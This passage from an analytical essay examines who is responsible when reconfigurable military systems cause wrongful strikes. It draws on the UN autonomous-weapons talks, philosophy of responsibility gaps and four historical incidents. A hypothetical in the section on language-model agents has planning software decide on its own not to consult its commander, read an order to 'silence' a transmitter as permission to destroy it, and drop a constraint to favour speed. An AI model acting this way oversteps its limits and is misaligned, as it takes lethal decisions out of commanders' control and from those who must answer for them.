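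The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft under discussion by states in the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), partly addresses this. Under the draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how such a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or that change its anticipated effects. Replacing a jammer with an armed drone changes the effects but modifies neither device. If a new combination counts as a modification, the rule covers the substitution, but no lawyer could complete the review in the three minutes before the strike. State Y would therefore have to review the permitted combinations beforehand and block the rest.

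Coalitions face a further difficulty because the draft only encourages states to exchange review practices. By the last day of the September 2026 talks, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must", according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, then stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. Two allies could therefore contribute parts to the same combination but have different duties to review it.

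### Human judgement and control in the UN talks

The 2025 draft centres on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states need this to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The GGE on LAWS listed measures for achieving it, including limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensuring that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. The draft also repeats the 2019 principle that accountability cannot pass to machines, and extends it to responsibility.

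States disagreed about whether the phrase created a new duty. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, moved it from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. Türkiye later insisted that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

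The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human judgement and control is one of the agreed elements, according to in den Bosch, who spoke at a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was removed, including references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability and traceability. Losing the reference to traceability matters most for systems whose parts and commanders change during use.

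The agreed description of an autonomous weapon may not cover the 09:17 strike in any case. The 2025 draft describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The chair recorded in September 2026 that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended, so State Y could not escape the rules by calling its software a planning tool. But the chair also distinguished targets that the system chooses within a category from a specific group of targets that the attacking personnel have determined themselves. If State Y's planners had chosen the site for the jammer and the software changed only the equipment, the strike might fall outside the description. The 2025 draft requires a responsible chain of command, but it has no rule on how one commander hands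 over to another.

The states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in November 2026 to decide the next step. In October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed treaty negotiations with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Conference decisions need consensus, so American and Russian opposition was enough to block the proposal. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop "an international instrument", according to JURIST, which links to the conference's draft final document. States will not decide whether the instrument is to be binding until the group has drafted it.

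## Where responsibility can be lost

A court or inquiry can apply these rules to the 09:17 strike only if it can connect the strike to particular people and establish what they knew. In a system of systems that changes during use, that connection can break at six points. Some breaks hide who was responsible, while others may mean that nobody was.

### Handovers and lost contact

When tactical control passes at 09:10, Commander A may reasonably assume that B is now watching everything the strike drones do, while B may reasonably assume that A will see the existing tasks through and that B is responsible only for new ones. Each would then leave the 09:14 substitution to the other, because it gives an existing task to a drone that B has just taken over. If the software still sends its alerts to A's screen, A ignores them as B's responsibility and B never receives them. Nobody checks the tasks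 for the seven minutes after the handover, although one officer was checking them before it.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes an operating manual as transferring control of a machine from its maker to its user. The manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, so the user can predict its behavior and fairly be held responsible for it. B took over the drones without anything equivalent for the software that assigns their tasks, and so gained authority without much control. Responsibility has probably not been lost, though, because either officer could have asked who would handle the tasks already under way, and whoever wrote the handover procedure could have required them to ask.

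Commanders can also die or lose contact. Hepworth and colleagues imagine an unmanned vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. It has orders to notify the commander, and make a recommendation, whenever a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

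Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as initiative that a commander would expect from a human subordinate. But the approval came after the vehicle had exceeded its limit, and by then the commander could have been dead. A later approval cannot supply authority that was missing at the time, and a commander is more likely to give one if the patient survives. Similarly, if Commander B lost radio contact at 09:12, B would have the authority to recall the drone but no way to do so, and A might be able to recall it but would no longer be authorized to. Investigators should then look for whoever decided that the software would continue rather than wait when nobody answered.

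### Approvals that outlive the plan

The staff approved the morning's plan with a jammer in it. When the jammer drops out at 09:14, the approval stays in the log, and the crew of the armed drone that takes over may see only that their task was approved. The details behind the approval can mislead them too. If the location in the plan is wrong by the width of a street, it might not matter for a jammer, which affects an area, but it could lead an armed drone to strike the wrong building.

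It is hard to approve every combination beforehand because combinations multiply. Take an invented network with 12 sensors, four decision points (people or machines that decide whether to act and with what) and eight weapons. If any sensor can feed any decision point, and any decision point can direct any weapon, the number of possible kill chains is:

12 × 4 × 8 = 384

Replacing one weapon changes 12 × 4 = 48 of these chains, or one in eight. Replacing a sensor changes 32, and replacing a decision point changes 96. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 48 would need 48 minutes, but only three minutes pass between the substitution and the strike.

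The actual review could take less work, since the 48 chains share a weapon and a reviewer might rule out many of them together. It could also take far more, because two chains that are safe separately may not be safe at the same time, and the 384 chains make 73,536 possible pairs.

An approval can also go out of date even when nobody has replaced any part of the system. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, warns that an AI system can behave predictably when a force validates it and then gradually become unpredictable in real use.

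### Data without a source

Militaries use data fusion software to merge data from many sensors into one picture. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle's speed as 45 mph while a camera tracker measures 38 mph. Good fusion software would identify both readings as probably coming from the same vehicle, with different delays and from different angles, and would show one vehicle instead of two. But if the software stores only the merged result, nobody can later see that the readings differed or check whether combining them was right.

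Holland Michel describes how a faulty detection by software can lead planners to assign a target military value it does not have and then commit weapons to it. Each person relies on the work of the one before, so if the first analyst could not have noticed the software's error, neither could the commander.

The location of the 09:17 target might have come from State X's surveillance drone, State Y's maps or a mixture of the two. If the log holds only the final coordinates, State X can blame the maps and State Y can blame the drone. The missing record prevents anyone from finding out who made the mistake, although it does not change who made it. The gap in the log may also be a separate failure by whoever decided that the system need not record its sources.

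### Interaction between systems

Some behaviour appears only when systems work together. Suppose that at 09:13 the cyber team reserves the radio frequencies that the jammer needs. The planning software can no longer use the jammer for its task, so it picks the next available unit, which happens to carry a weapon. The cyber team and the software have both followed their rules, and neither would have caused the strike alone. They belong to different states, which may never have tested them together.

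People are part of these interactions too. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat a person and a machine as two decision loops that may run at different speeds, and look for failures where the output of one becomes the input of the other. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. Small changes in the data make it revise the order so often that the controller cannot understand the recommendations in time. The controller may then ignore the software, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. A test of the software alone might show that its output was unstable, but not how the controller would respond.

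Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, uses the broader term "distributed agency" for what happens in such cases. Bode argues that agency, the capacity to decide and act, arises from the interaction between people and machines and does not belong to either separately. Each interaction falls on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency. An air defence operator who has seconds to approve a launch is near the machine end, especially since people under stress tend to trust automated outputs more than their own judgement. In the worked case, the 09:10 transfer is near the human end and the 09:14 substitution is near the machine end. A modern force runs many such interactions at once, with systems feeding data to each other, so the room for human decisions can shrink even if no single step removes much of it.

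Bode points out that sharing agency between people and software is awkward for international law, which has to address human beings. But responsibility does not have to be shared in the same way. As software contributes more to a decision, the people involved have less influence over the result but keep all of the responsibility.

### When software takes over initiative and interpretation

No person chose the 09:14 substitution. If the planning software follows fixed rules, investigators can at least find the rule that allowed it and the person who wrote that rule. This is much harder if the software is an agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, and checks its results until it meets the goal.

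It is unclear how far armed forces already use these agents to merge data and manage battles. Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found no public evidence that Anduril's battle-management platform, Lattice, has one at its core. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department promises to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its innovation unit has announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

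Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents attractive to armed forces and argues that the same features weaken human judgement. In the last column, State Y's planning software is assumed to be an agent of this kind.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What might happen at 09:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Task sensors and other equipment without asking, and decide when to consult a person | It decides that the substitution is too minor to raise with Commander B |
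| Interpretation | Make sense of orders, reports and conflicting data in free text | It reads an order to "silence" a transmitter as permission to destroy it |
| Goal-oriented behaviour | Split a goal into smaller goals and reorder them as things change | It puts speed first and drops the aim of leaving the building intact |
| Dynamic memory | Store past observations and decisions and use them later | It recalls that a jammer failed the day before and prefers a drone |

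States and scholars want human judgement in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, dignity and the ability to assign responsibility. Davidovic argues that, for any of these purposes, human judgement must at least help to explain and justify the outcome. Which targets a force strikes depends heavily on how the data is sorted and interpreted. Davidovic concludes that if an agent does this work, human judgement no longer usefully explains the outcome, and the force does not meet the UN draft's requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

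Davidovic accepts that human judgement need not be present at every step, but considers the judgement people exercise when they build and test the agent too remote. By the time of a strike, the agent has turned the commander's goal into goals of its own and changed the context in which it interprets them, so neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain much about the strike. People could also monitor the agent, but Davidovic thinks no person could follow so much processing as it happens, so the monitor would have to be another AI system. Its human supervisors would then be judging whether the agents were working properly, not whether the target was the right one.

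Armed forces are most likely to object that a person still approves the strike. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect. The police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for it.

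This comparison is persuasive if Commander B sees only what the agent has selected. It is weaker if B has independent access to the evidence and time to use it. B could then open the surveillance feed and look for people in the building, much as a prosecutor can ask for the whole file. The comparison also understates the problem, because the agent, unlike the police officer who hides the alibi, cannot be to blame.

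Davidovic bases the argument on how these agents work in general, not on tests of a military one. Davidovic considers a ban on using them to merge data and manage battles unrealistic, and instead recommends new testing methods, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and control layers that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. A fixed rule that stopped the software from assigning any weapon would be one such control. How far human judgement can acceptably be from the outcome remains an open question.

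Even with all the evidence, a commander may be unable to judge the software's recommendation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the board game Go against one of the world's best players, made a move that shocked expert commentators and later proved decisive. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, expects military planning software to produce similar surprises. If B had received an alert at 09:14, B might not have known whether choosing the armed drone was a blunder or inspired.

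Simpson also imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's defences engage 1,000 targets in five seconds. The operator technically approves every shot but could hardly be responsible for any particular one. In Simpson's view, responsibility in such cases moves from commanders to the people and institutions that authorise the system and regulate its use.

### The responsibility-gap argument

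Sometimes there may be nobody for responsibility to move to. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war. Adapted to systems that change during operations, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. In some reconfigured systems, nobody has both.
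3. So some harms have no responsible person.

Matthias's examples are machines that learn. In one, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he or she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Reconfiguration can have a similar result without any learning, because each part can stay as its maker designed it while the combination becomes one that nobody had in mind.

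Matthias also accepted that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault, and that society shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that sharing the cost is not enough in war. Respect for an enemy requires that someone can take responsibility for killing them, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the person was killed. Sparrow allows for occasional accidents, but holds that using a weapon is wrong if it typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

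Sparrow's example is an aircraft that, for reasons of its own, knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The more autonomous such a machine is, the less fair it seems to blame its designers or its commander, yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. State Y's planning software need not be nearly this sophisticated. Any gap in responsibility in the worked case therefore comes from the difficulty of predicting what the combination will do, as in Matthias's argument, and not from a machine with aims of its own.

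### Does responsibility need control and foresight?

Some philosophers reject the first step. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility, in advance, for whatever an autonomous device does. A general in State Y could accept this responsibility for the planning software. That would give the victims' relatives someone to question and State Y someone to dismiss, but it would not make the general blameworthy for something nobody could have foreseen.

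Simpson similarly holds that some person or organisation is always responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon, although there may be nobody to blame. A force might reasonably use a system that sometimes kills a civilian by mistake, provided the expected good outweighs the harm and the risk to civilians is lower than it would be without the system and as low as the technology allows. Control and foresight therefore seem necessary for blame, though not for strict accountability of the Australian kind.

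Blame may also require less foresight than the argument assumes. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies to Sparrow that a commander's competence matters morally, not only what the commander knew or intended. Schieman's example is Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a girl in Iraq and killed three members of her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors did not order or intend the crime, but they were at fault for leaving him on duty. By the same reasoning, officers who deploy a weapon they have reason to distrust share the blame for what it does. Schieman expects new weapons to demand more foresight and skill from commanders, so that more people may share the blame.

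The comparison works only where there was a warning. Green's superiors had several, but the officers in the worked case may have had none if nobody had ever seen the software replace a jammer with a weapon.

### Is there always a chain of human decisions?

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always someone to hold responsible. They reason that people make a series of decisions about any autonomous system before it goes into use, so "a chain of responsibility is always present". This is true of the worked case in one sense, since people bought the planning software, switched it on, approved the plan and arranged the 09:10 transfer.

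But a chain of decisions shows only that people contributed to the strike. According to the argument for a gap, responsibility requires one person with both control and foresight, and a chain can be complete without including such a person. Hepworth and colleagues also have in mind a system that somebody chose to deploy, but nobody chose to deploy the combination that formed at 09:14. They propose securing accountability at the level of the whole military unit, which is hard to do when the parts belong to two states that share no unit.

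*The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that the commander in Sparrow's example keeps control in the relevant sense, because the commander could have chosen not to activate the weapon. In the worked case, this points to whoever switched on the planning software rather than to Commander B, who activated nothing. This is useful because investigators might otherwise look only at the people in charge at 09:17. But someone who can switch a system off may still be unable to foresee what it will do.

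How foreseeable a harm was depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that the software would send this drone to this building at 09:17, but an officer who allowed it to substitute any available unit could easily have predicted that it might one day select a weapon. Matthias sets a high standard for foresight, rejecting statistical predictions because they do not guarantee against any particular error. Yet Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer could be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning. This weakens the argument considerably, because it allows people to be responsible for running a foreseeable kind of risk even when they could not foresee the exact result.

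Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer mathematical support for the gap. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals. Nobody bears responsibility without having helped to cause the outcome, nobody bears more than they could have predicted, at least one participant bears a significant share, and the shares add up to the whole. They prove that no division can meet all four conditions if people and machines influence each other in a loop and the machines' autonomy exceeds a threshold:

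threshold = 1 − 1/n

Here n is the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and autonomy is a score from 0 to 1 for how far a machine acts outside human approval and on beliefs its supervisor does not share. For a loop of two, the threshold is 0.5. In a simplified calculation with an autonomy score of 0.6, each participant can predict at most 0.4 of the outcome, and so can bear responsibility for no more than that. Together they can bear at most 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for which nobody is responsible. Auditing and oversight cannot remove this remainder if the level of autonomy stays the same.

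The proof assumes the four conditions and does not establish that responsibility meets them. The condition that shares must add up to a whole is doubtful. If several people can each be fully responsible for their own failures, there is no fixed total to divide and so no remainder. The theorem may not cover the 09:17 strike in any case, because nobody's response reaches the software between the substitution and the strike, so the loop that the theorem requires is missing.

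A long chain of human decisions can make responsibility harder to assign. Philosophers speak of the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what, or when each contribution is too small or too reasonable to deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to ascribe as systems grow more complex. Holland Michel makes the same point about a chart from the 2018 UN talks that showed contact between people and machines at every stage of a weapon's life. More contacts can make it harder to work out who is responsible, although the chart implied that each one adds accountability.

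### Nobody responsible, or nobody found

The problem of many hands covers two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, a person is responsible but investigators cannot identify them, and better records would help. In the second, investigators could know everything and still find that nobody had enough control and foresight to be blameworthy. Most of the breaks in the worked case look like the first situation.

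| Point of loss | Who might be responsible, if the records were complete | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear handover | Commanders A and B, or whoever wrote the procedure | Finding the person |
| Commander dead or out of contact | Whoever decided that the software would carry on | Finding the person |
| Approval for an earlier combination | Whoever let a new unit inherit the old approval | Finding the person |
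| Data without a source | Whoever supplied the wrong location or chose not to keep its source | Finding the person |
| Task chosen by software | Whoever allowed it to assign weapons, if that kind of result was foreseeable | Either |
| Interaction between systems | Possibly nobody, if no reasonable test would have revealed it | Nobody to find |

These problems also weaken different kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. If records are missing, the guilty person is just as culpable but no longer has to explain anything to the victims or the public. If an interaction was unforeseeable, it may be that nobody is culpable, yet both states could still appoint someone to explain what happened.

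Holland Michel uses the term "accountability surface" for the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held accountable for undue harm. It is adapted from "attack surface", the computer security term for how open a system is to hacking. It is meant to replace the yes-or-no question of whether there is a human in the loop with the question of whether a new tool makes accountability more or less likely in practice. The term covers planning software, even if nobody would call it a weapon, and cases in which a force blames the wrong person or gives a mild reprimand for a decision that killed several civilians.

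The metaphor has no unit of measurement, but a rough one could be the share of possible kill chains that a named person has approved and must answer for. In the invented network, if a force starts with such a person for each of the 384 chains and then replaces one weapon, the share falls to 336 out of 384, or 87.5%, until someone reviews the new chains. Holland Michel recommends mapping possible failures in advance and asking who would answer for each. The measure would show how much of that work was out of date at any moment, but not how well the named people could do their jobs.

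If unforeseeable interactions are rare, they resemble the accidents that Sparrow regards as regrettable but inevitable. If they become a typical result of letting software regroup forces during an operation, Sparrow's principle would forbid that practice. Telling which is true requires records that separate the strikes for which someone was responsible from those for which no one was. A force that keeps poor records can therefore describe almost any wrong strike as an accident.

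## Four incidents and who was held to account

Sometimes nobody is held to account for a wrong strike even when it is well documented. When US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, investigators compiled thousands of pages of evidence, yet no court convicted anyone. Patriot air defence missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003, a US gunship wrecked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, and a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. In all four cases, something important had changed since anyone last checked the plan. The known consequences range from none to the removal of officers from command.

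### Two helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition task force patrolled a no-fly zone in northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. US Air Force F-15 fighters flew in from Turkey to look for Iraqi aircraft. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, was responsible for tracking everything in the zone and telling the fighters what was there. US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officers and officials to Kurdish towns. All of them served under one American general, so the task force was formally a directed system of systems.

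On 14 April 1994 two Black Hawks were inside the zone when two F-15s arrived. At 10:22 the lead fighter pilot reported an unknown radar contact. An AWACS controller replied that the screen showed nothing there and, on a second call, acknowledged a contact without identifying it. The fighters flew past to look. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters, which carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, for Soviet-built Hinds of the kind Iraq flew. The wingman replied only that he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation. At about 10:30 each fighter fired a missile. All 26 people in the helicopters died: 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turks, two Britons and a French officer.

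Electronic identification should have prevented this. A fighter sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The Black Hawks were using a code valid only outside the zone, apparently because nobody had told their crews that a different one applied inside it. A separate encrypted query gave the lead pilot at most a momentary friendly reply, and investigators never settled why. The fighter pilots and helicopter crews could not talk to each other because the fighters used jam-resistant radios that did not work with the helicopters' sets. The helicopter crews had been speaking to a different AWACS controller on a different frequency. That controller had known about their flight, but the label marking them as friendly disappeared from the screens shortly before the fighters called.

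Air Force investigators blamed the pilots for the misidentification and the AWACS crew for failing to intervene. They also found that the task force had never properly integrated the helicopters into its air operations. The task force's orders barred all aircraft from entering the zone until fighters had swept it, but the Army's helicopters had long been going in first. The daily schedule listed their flights without useful times or routes.

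Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, explained how this could happen in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called the process practical drift, meaning that what people do moves slowly away from the written rules. It works roughly like this:

1. Planners write rules for the whole operation, on the assumption that its units will depend closely on each other.
2. In daily work the units seldom interact, and each finds some of the rules awkward. Each adapts them in ways that make sense locally.
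3. Nothing goes wrong, so newcomers learn the adapted practice as the normal one.
4. An unusual event suddenly makes the units depend on each other. Each follows its own practice while assuming that the others follow the rules.

The orders gave the F-15 pilots good reason to think that no friendly aircraft was ahead of them, and the helicopter crews had equally good reason to think that their flight was routine. Together, these beliefs could be lethal even if neither group was reckless.

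Drift is harder to trace than the reconfiguration in the worked case, where the 09:14 substitution happens at a particular minute and the software can log it. In Iraq nobody ordered or approved the change, so investigators had no entry to find. Snook's account also makes blame seem rather irrelevant, since nearly everyone behaved as others in the same job would have. That argument is more convincing for the pilots and controllers than for the headquarters, where it was somebody's job to compare practice with the rules. The helicopters had been entering the zone early for long enough that a check would have found it.

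The Air Force charged the wingman, a lieutenant colonel, with 26 counts of negligent homicide and with dereliction of duty, but dropped the case after a preliminary hearing. The lead pilot testified under immunity. Five AWACS officers faced dereliction charges, but only one, Captain Jim Wang, went before a court martial, which acquitted him in June 1995. Many of the bereaved were angry, and in August the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, reviewed the outcome. He added severe criticism to several officers' records and barred five of them, including both pilots, from flying duties for at least three years. He in effect distinguished accountability from liability, reasoning that an officer whom no court could convict had still failed to meet the service's standards.

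### The Patriot shootings, 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It can defend troops against aircraft and against ballistic missiles, which arrive so fast that the designers let the computer fire on its own. In automatic mode, the computer engages anything it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch.

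During the invasion of Iraq, a US battery near the Kuwaiti border was operating in isolation because its communications equipment had not arrived. On 23 March 2003, its computer classified an approaching aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft was a British Tornado bomber returning to base. The battery's crew queried the Tornado's transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both of the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

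The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, did not find a single cause. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, since they covered weapons from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery had no access to the wider picture of friendly aircraft that its headquarters could have provided. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system. (The Army later changed that training.)

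The next day a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after the aircraft's warning equipment showed the radar locking on. Nobody was hurt, but by then air and ground crews on the same side had reason to fear each other.

On 2 April the computers showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs what followed in *Army of None* (2018). Commanders had kept the launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss to reduce the risk of another mistake. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness, intending only that the crew prepare. But the battery's computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Interference between Patriot radars operating close together may have created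 the false track.

The Navy pilot's death is the closest historical parallel to the 09:14 substitution. Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, and automatic mode was a normal setting against ballistic missiles. With both in place, an order to prepare the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. The officer who gave the order did not decide to attack, and the crew did not press a launch button. Any search for who was responsible has to look earlier, at those who introduced the precaution without checking how it would combine with the computer's settings.

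The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between batteries and the rest of the air defences, and the heavy reliance on automatic operation. It also drew attention to how rare real targets were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles:

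41,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 4,556

For each real missile, then, there were more than 4,500 friendly flights near the batteries. Even a tiny rate of misclassification per flight could produce more false alarms than correct ones. A crew that had practised mainly against simulated attacks would have learned to expect most alarms to be correct.

No charge or disciplinary measure against any Patriot soldier or officer became public. In the Tornado case, the RAF could examine its own aircraft and routes, and it published a frank account that gave the dead men's families an explanation. But it had no power over the battery's crew and their superiors, who answered to the US Army.

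### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In late September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, and Afghan troops with US special forces fought to retake it. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a trauma hospital in the city and had sent its coordinates to the US military days before the attack. Early on 3 October a US AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires guns from its side, attacked the hospital's main building for about half an hour. It fired 211 shells and killed 42 people: 24 patients, 14 staff and four relatives looking after patients.

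The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building some 400 metres away, which the Taliban were thought to hold. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, published its investigation in April 2016. The gunship had taken off early to respond to a report of troops under fire, so its crew missed their normal briefing and left without the list of sites they must not attack. A communications system then failed in flight, so headquarters could not send the list. After what the crew believed was a missile attack, they moved several miles further out, where their sensors were less accurate.

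When the crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the sensors pointed at an empty field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had been given from the ground, and found the hospital. When the gunship was closer, a crew member entered the coordinates again, and this time the sensors pointed at the right building. The crew discussed the difference but kept to the target they had picked by eye.

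The ground commander who authorised the attack could not see either building and relied on the crew's description. The crew assumed he knew what was there. He should not have had the power to approve this target without better information, under the rule that authority should not exceed ability. Just before firing, the crew also sent the hospital's location to their headquarters at Bagram airfield. Staff there had the list that included the hospital but did not match the location to it. MSF telephoned at about 02:20, roughly 12 minutes after the firing began, to say that its hospital was under attack. The attack ended about 18 minutes after the call.

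Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. It sent no one to a criminal court. General Joseph Votel, the commander whose testimony on Yemen appears in Australian doctrine as a model of accountability, announced the findings. He accepted that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but denied that this was a war crime, because they had not known the building was a hospital. MSF, which had already called for an independent international inquiry, objected that the military had investigated itself. The United States paid $6,000 to the families of the dead.

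Votel's reasoning would not settle the matter before a court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt, and an independent inquiry could have examined whether the second, correct sensor reading had made the crew aware of a serious risk. Still, Kunduz led to more discipline than the other three incidents, and outsiders can see from the published findings roughly which failure each sanction was for.

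### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab was hit during a wave of American strikes. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press), and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives at least 175.

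Several organisations contributed to the strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a source familiar with the preliminary findings, who said that US Central Command used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The campaign also relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces this software to a 2017 Pentagon initiative to bring AI to fighting forces. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for them.

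The most important change was to the target. Satellite images showed that someone had added new walls and a separate entrance, and public information placed a school on the site, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Accurate coordinates could therefore still lead to the wrong building. The Pentagon had also changed its procedures. In 2022 it launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, as Allam (2026) describes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and widened the categories of targets.

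#### What officials have said

President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation. An investigation reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

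Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in October that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

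#### What the press has reported

Nearly everything else about the cause comes from unnamed sources, and their accounts differ on what failed. Three told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, instead reported two central failures: the people preparing the strike missed a note an analyst had made years earlier about changes at the site, and the relevant systems did not exchange data.

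Both versions may be true, but they suggest that different people were responsible. Officials who dismissed a warning on their screens had a chance to prevent the strike. A planner who never received the analyst's note had no such chance, so the question is who left the systems unconnected. A short explanation in the published report could settle this.

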